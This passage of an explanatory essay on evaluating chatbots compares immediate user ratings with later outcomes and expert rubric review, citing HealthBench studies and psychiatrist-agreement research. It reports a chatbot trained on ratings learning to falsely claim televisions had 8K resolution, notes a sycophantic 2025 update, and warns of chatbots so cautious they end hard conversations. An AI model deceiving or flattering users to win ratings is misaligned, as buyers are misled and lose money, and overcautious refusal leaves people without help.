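| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
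| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid £600 when £480 would have been enough scored 0.8. By this measure, customers of the first version would have been better off on average buying nothing, yet their immediate ratings were as high as the other group's.

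This is probably because a chatbot trained on immediate ratings can raise its ratings by making customers expect too much. The first version learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Such a claim lowers the rating once the customer knows the truth.

Advice about a quarrel is much harder to check than a television's resolution. In the experiment, the researchers hid one clear fact so that customers had to rely on the chatbot, and customers learned it within minutes. A simulated outcome of a quarrel would be a language model's guess about how the partner would react, based only on the user's account. If the guess is wrong, training will reward the wrong advice. For personal advice, it is safer to wait and ask real users what happened.

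Hindsight can mislead people too. If 100 people try a treatment because a chatbot correctly told them it works for 70% of patients, about 30 may regret taking the advice, although it was sound. Someone who left her partner on a chatbot's advice may defend the decision because she can't easily undo it. A company should therefore compare average later ratings between versions of the chatbot rather than treat each regret as the chatbot's mistake.

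### Reviewing replies against a rubric

Follow-up takes time, and some harm is too serious to leave undetected until then. Experts can review a reply immediately. A rubric makes it clearer what they are judging by listing specific criteria with points for each. For example, a reply to a woman with sudden chest pain might earn eight points for telling her to call an ambulance and lose six for suggesting that she wait until morning.

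The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, with criteria written by physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had judged whether a reply met a criterion, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They answered "met" 77% of the time, and if they had answered at random in that proportion, they would have disagreed in about 35% of cases.

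*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found a similar level of agreement. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items (a kappa of 0.51). But their total scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale where a perfect reply gets 1, so a single physician's score for one reply is very imprecise.

Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the replies. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared the judgments of two groups of physicians on Chinese medical questions. Agreement was low in about 6% of cases for each of the three models that the groups agreed on most, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and for Claude Opus 4.6. A company therefore has to measure how well experts agree about its own chatbot instead of relying on a published figure.

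OpenAI's newest version, HealthBench Professional, was released in April 2026 and covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric, according to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*. This should remove careless criteria, but it may also hide real disagreement among doctors. OpenAI says that its model outperforms physicians on this test. A high score means that a reply meets the physicians' criteria, but it does not show whether patients who followed the reply recovered.

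Writing good criteria takes time, and some judgments don't fit into a list. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for an AI tool that drafts medical notes, taking a median of 18 minutes per case. They were mostly confident in the results, but some found the criteria too generic. One felt they had to invent differences between equally good notes in some cases. Reviewers should therefore also be able to mark two replies as equal and report problems that aren't on the list.

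### The case against overruling users

Experts may disagree too much with one another to provide a clear standard for judging user ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had trained together for 90 minutes in using the scales. Even so, the reliability of a single rating ranged from .087 to .295 across eight qualities, below the .40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked encouraging suicide or self-harm than about replies concerning ADHD.

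The lowest figure was for whether a reply made the limits of an AI's role clear. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 96% of the time. Averaging those scores would give a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought the reply deserved.

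Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession. The four AI models may also have written fairly similar replies, which would lower reliability even if the raters shared the same standards. But neither limitation explains a consistent two-point gap on the same replies.

Experts also lack information that users have. "The same response might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another," one of the psychiatrists said. Suppose a chatbot helps a woman plan to move back in with her mother, and an expert flags the reply for encouraging dependence. The woman may know that her mother is ill and wants her there, but have seen no reason to tell the chatbot.

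Finally, experts may impose their own values. A patient with incurable cancer might thank a chatbot for helping her decide against another round of chemotherapy, while a doctor might mark the reply as harmful because treatment could have given her two more months. If she understood that, the doctor has no special authority to say that two months are worth the nausea. Adults are entitled to make choices that experts consider unwise, and a company that trains its chatbot to steer them away from those choices takes away some of that freedom.

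This objection is strong when the user knew what she was choosing, but weaker when the chatbot misled her. The shoppers who returned their televisions had given the chatbot good ratings because they believed something false. They changed their minds when they learned the truth, without anyone overruling them. Asking users again is therefore less paternalistic than relying on experts alone. A company should prefer it when the possible harm is mild and reversible, but it can't wait to ask again when a user may take a fatal dose.

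The objection also doesn't cover harm to other people. If a chatbot writes a cruel message for a user to send to their partner, the partner never rates the conversation, so the user's thumbs-up can't show whether the reply was acceptable.

### Missing facts and different values

When two sides disagree, it helps to ask whether they would still disagree if they knew all the relevant facts. If not, the company should look for those facts. If so, more ratings won't resolve the disagreement, and someone has to choose whose values the chatbot should follow.

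| Disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|
| A user says that a formula works, and an expert says that the totals are wrong | Testing the formula |
| A user likes a diet plan, and a dietitian thinks it is dangerous for her | Her medical history and research on the diet |
| A user felt understood, and an expert thinks the reply was canned | Nothing more is needed, because the user is the authority on how she felt |
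| Two psychiatrists disagree about whether every reply should mention that the chatbot isn't a professional | A trial of the reminder, and then a decision about how to weigh its effects |
| A patient prefers time at home, and her doctor prefers longer survival | Making sure that she knows the facts, and then respecting her choice |

Many disagreements involve both facts and values. Suppose a trial found that the reminder led three more users in 100 to seek professional help but caused five more to end the conversation and get no help. The two psychiatrists might then agree. If they didn't, they would be arguing about how to weigh one group against the other instead of guessing how large the groups are.

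The physicians' ratings in HealthBench suggest that missing information causes more disagreement than medical uncertainty does. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out information or was ambiguous. When the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). So reviewers should see as much of the conversation as privacy allows, and a company might ask users to add missing background. But this wouldn't end most disagreements, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

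When experts disagree about values, Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping each expert's rating separate, with a statement of the approach behind it, instead of averaging the ratings. They also suggest that a chatbot should be more cautious, or involve a person, where experts disagree most. That makes sense for suicide, but a chatbot so cautious that it ends a conversation whenever the subject is difficult may leave some people with nobody to talk to.

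### Rules for conflicting results

The company with the warmer chatbot might now make it a rule to fix any reply confirmed to be medically dangerous, however many users liked it, and to accept users' own reports of whether they felt understood. If the warmer version got better ratings but its users were worse off a month later, the company would delay the release and look for the cause. It could also require someone to investigate expert testers' concerns before a release. Such a rule might have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025.

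The rules also have to suit the amount of data. Suppose the company will release the warmer version only if it doesn't raise the rate of harmful advice by more than one percentage point. If experts read 200 conversations from each version and find harm in 4% of both, the true rate for the warmer version could still be almost four points higher than the other's. To rule out a rise of more than one point, they would have to read about 3,000 conversations from each version. At 18 minutes per conversation, that would take 900 hours per version.

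Few companies will do the full review for every update. They could reserve it for major changes, or concentrate it on topics such as medicines and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. For a smaller update, a company could decide in advance what result would make it go back to the old version, then release the new one to a limited number of users and follow up with them.
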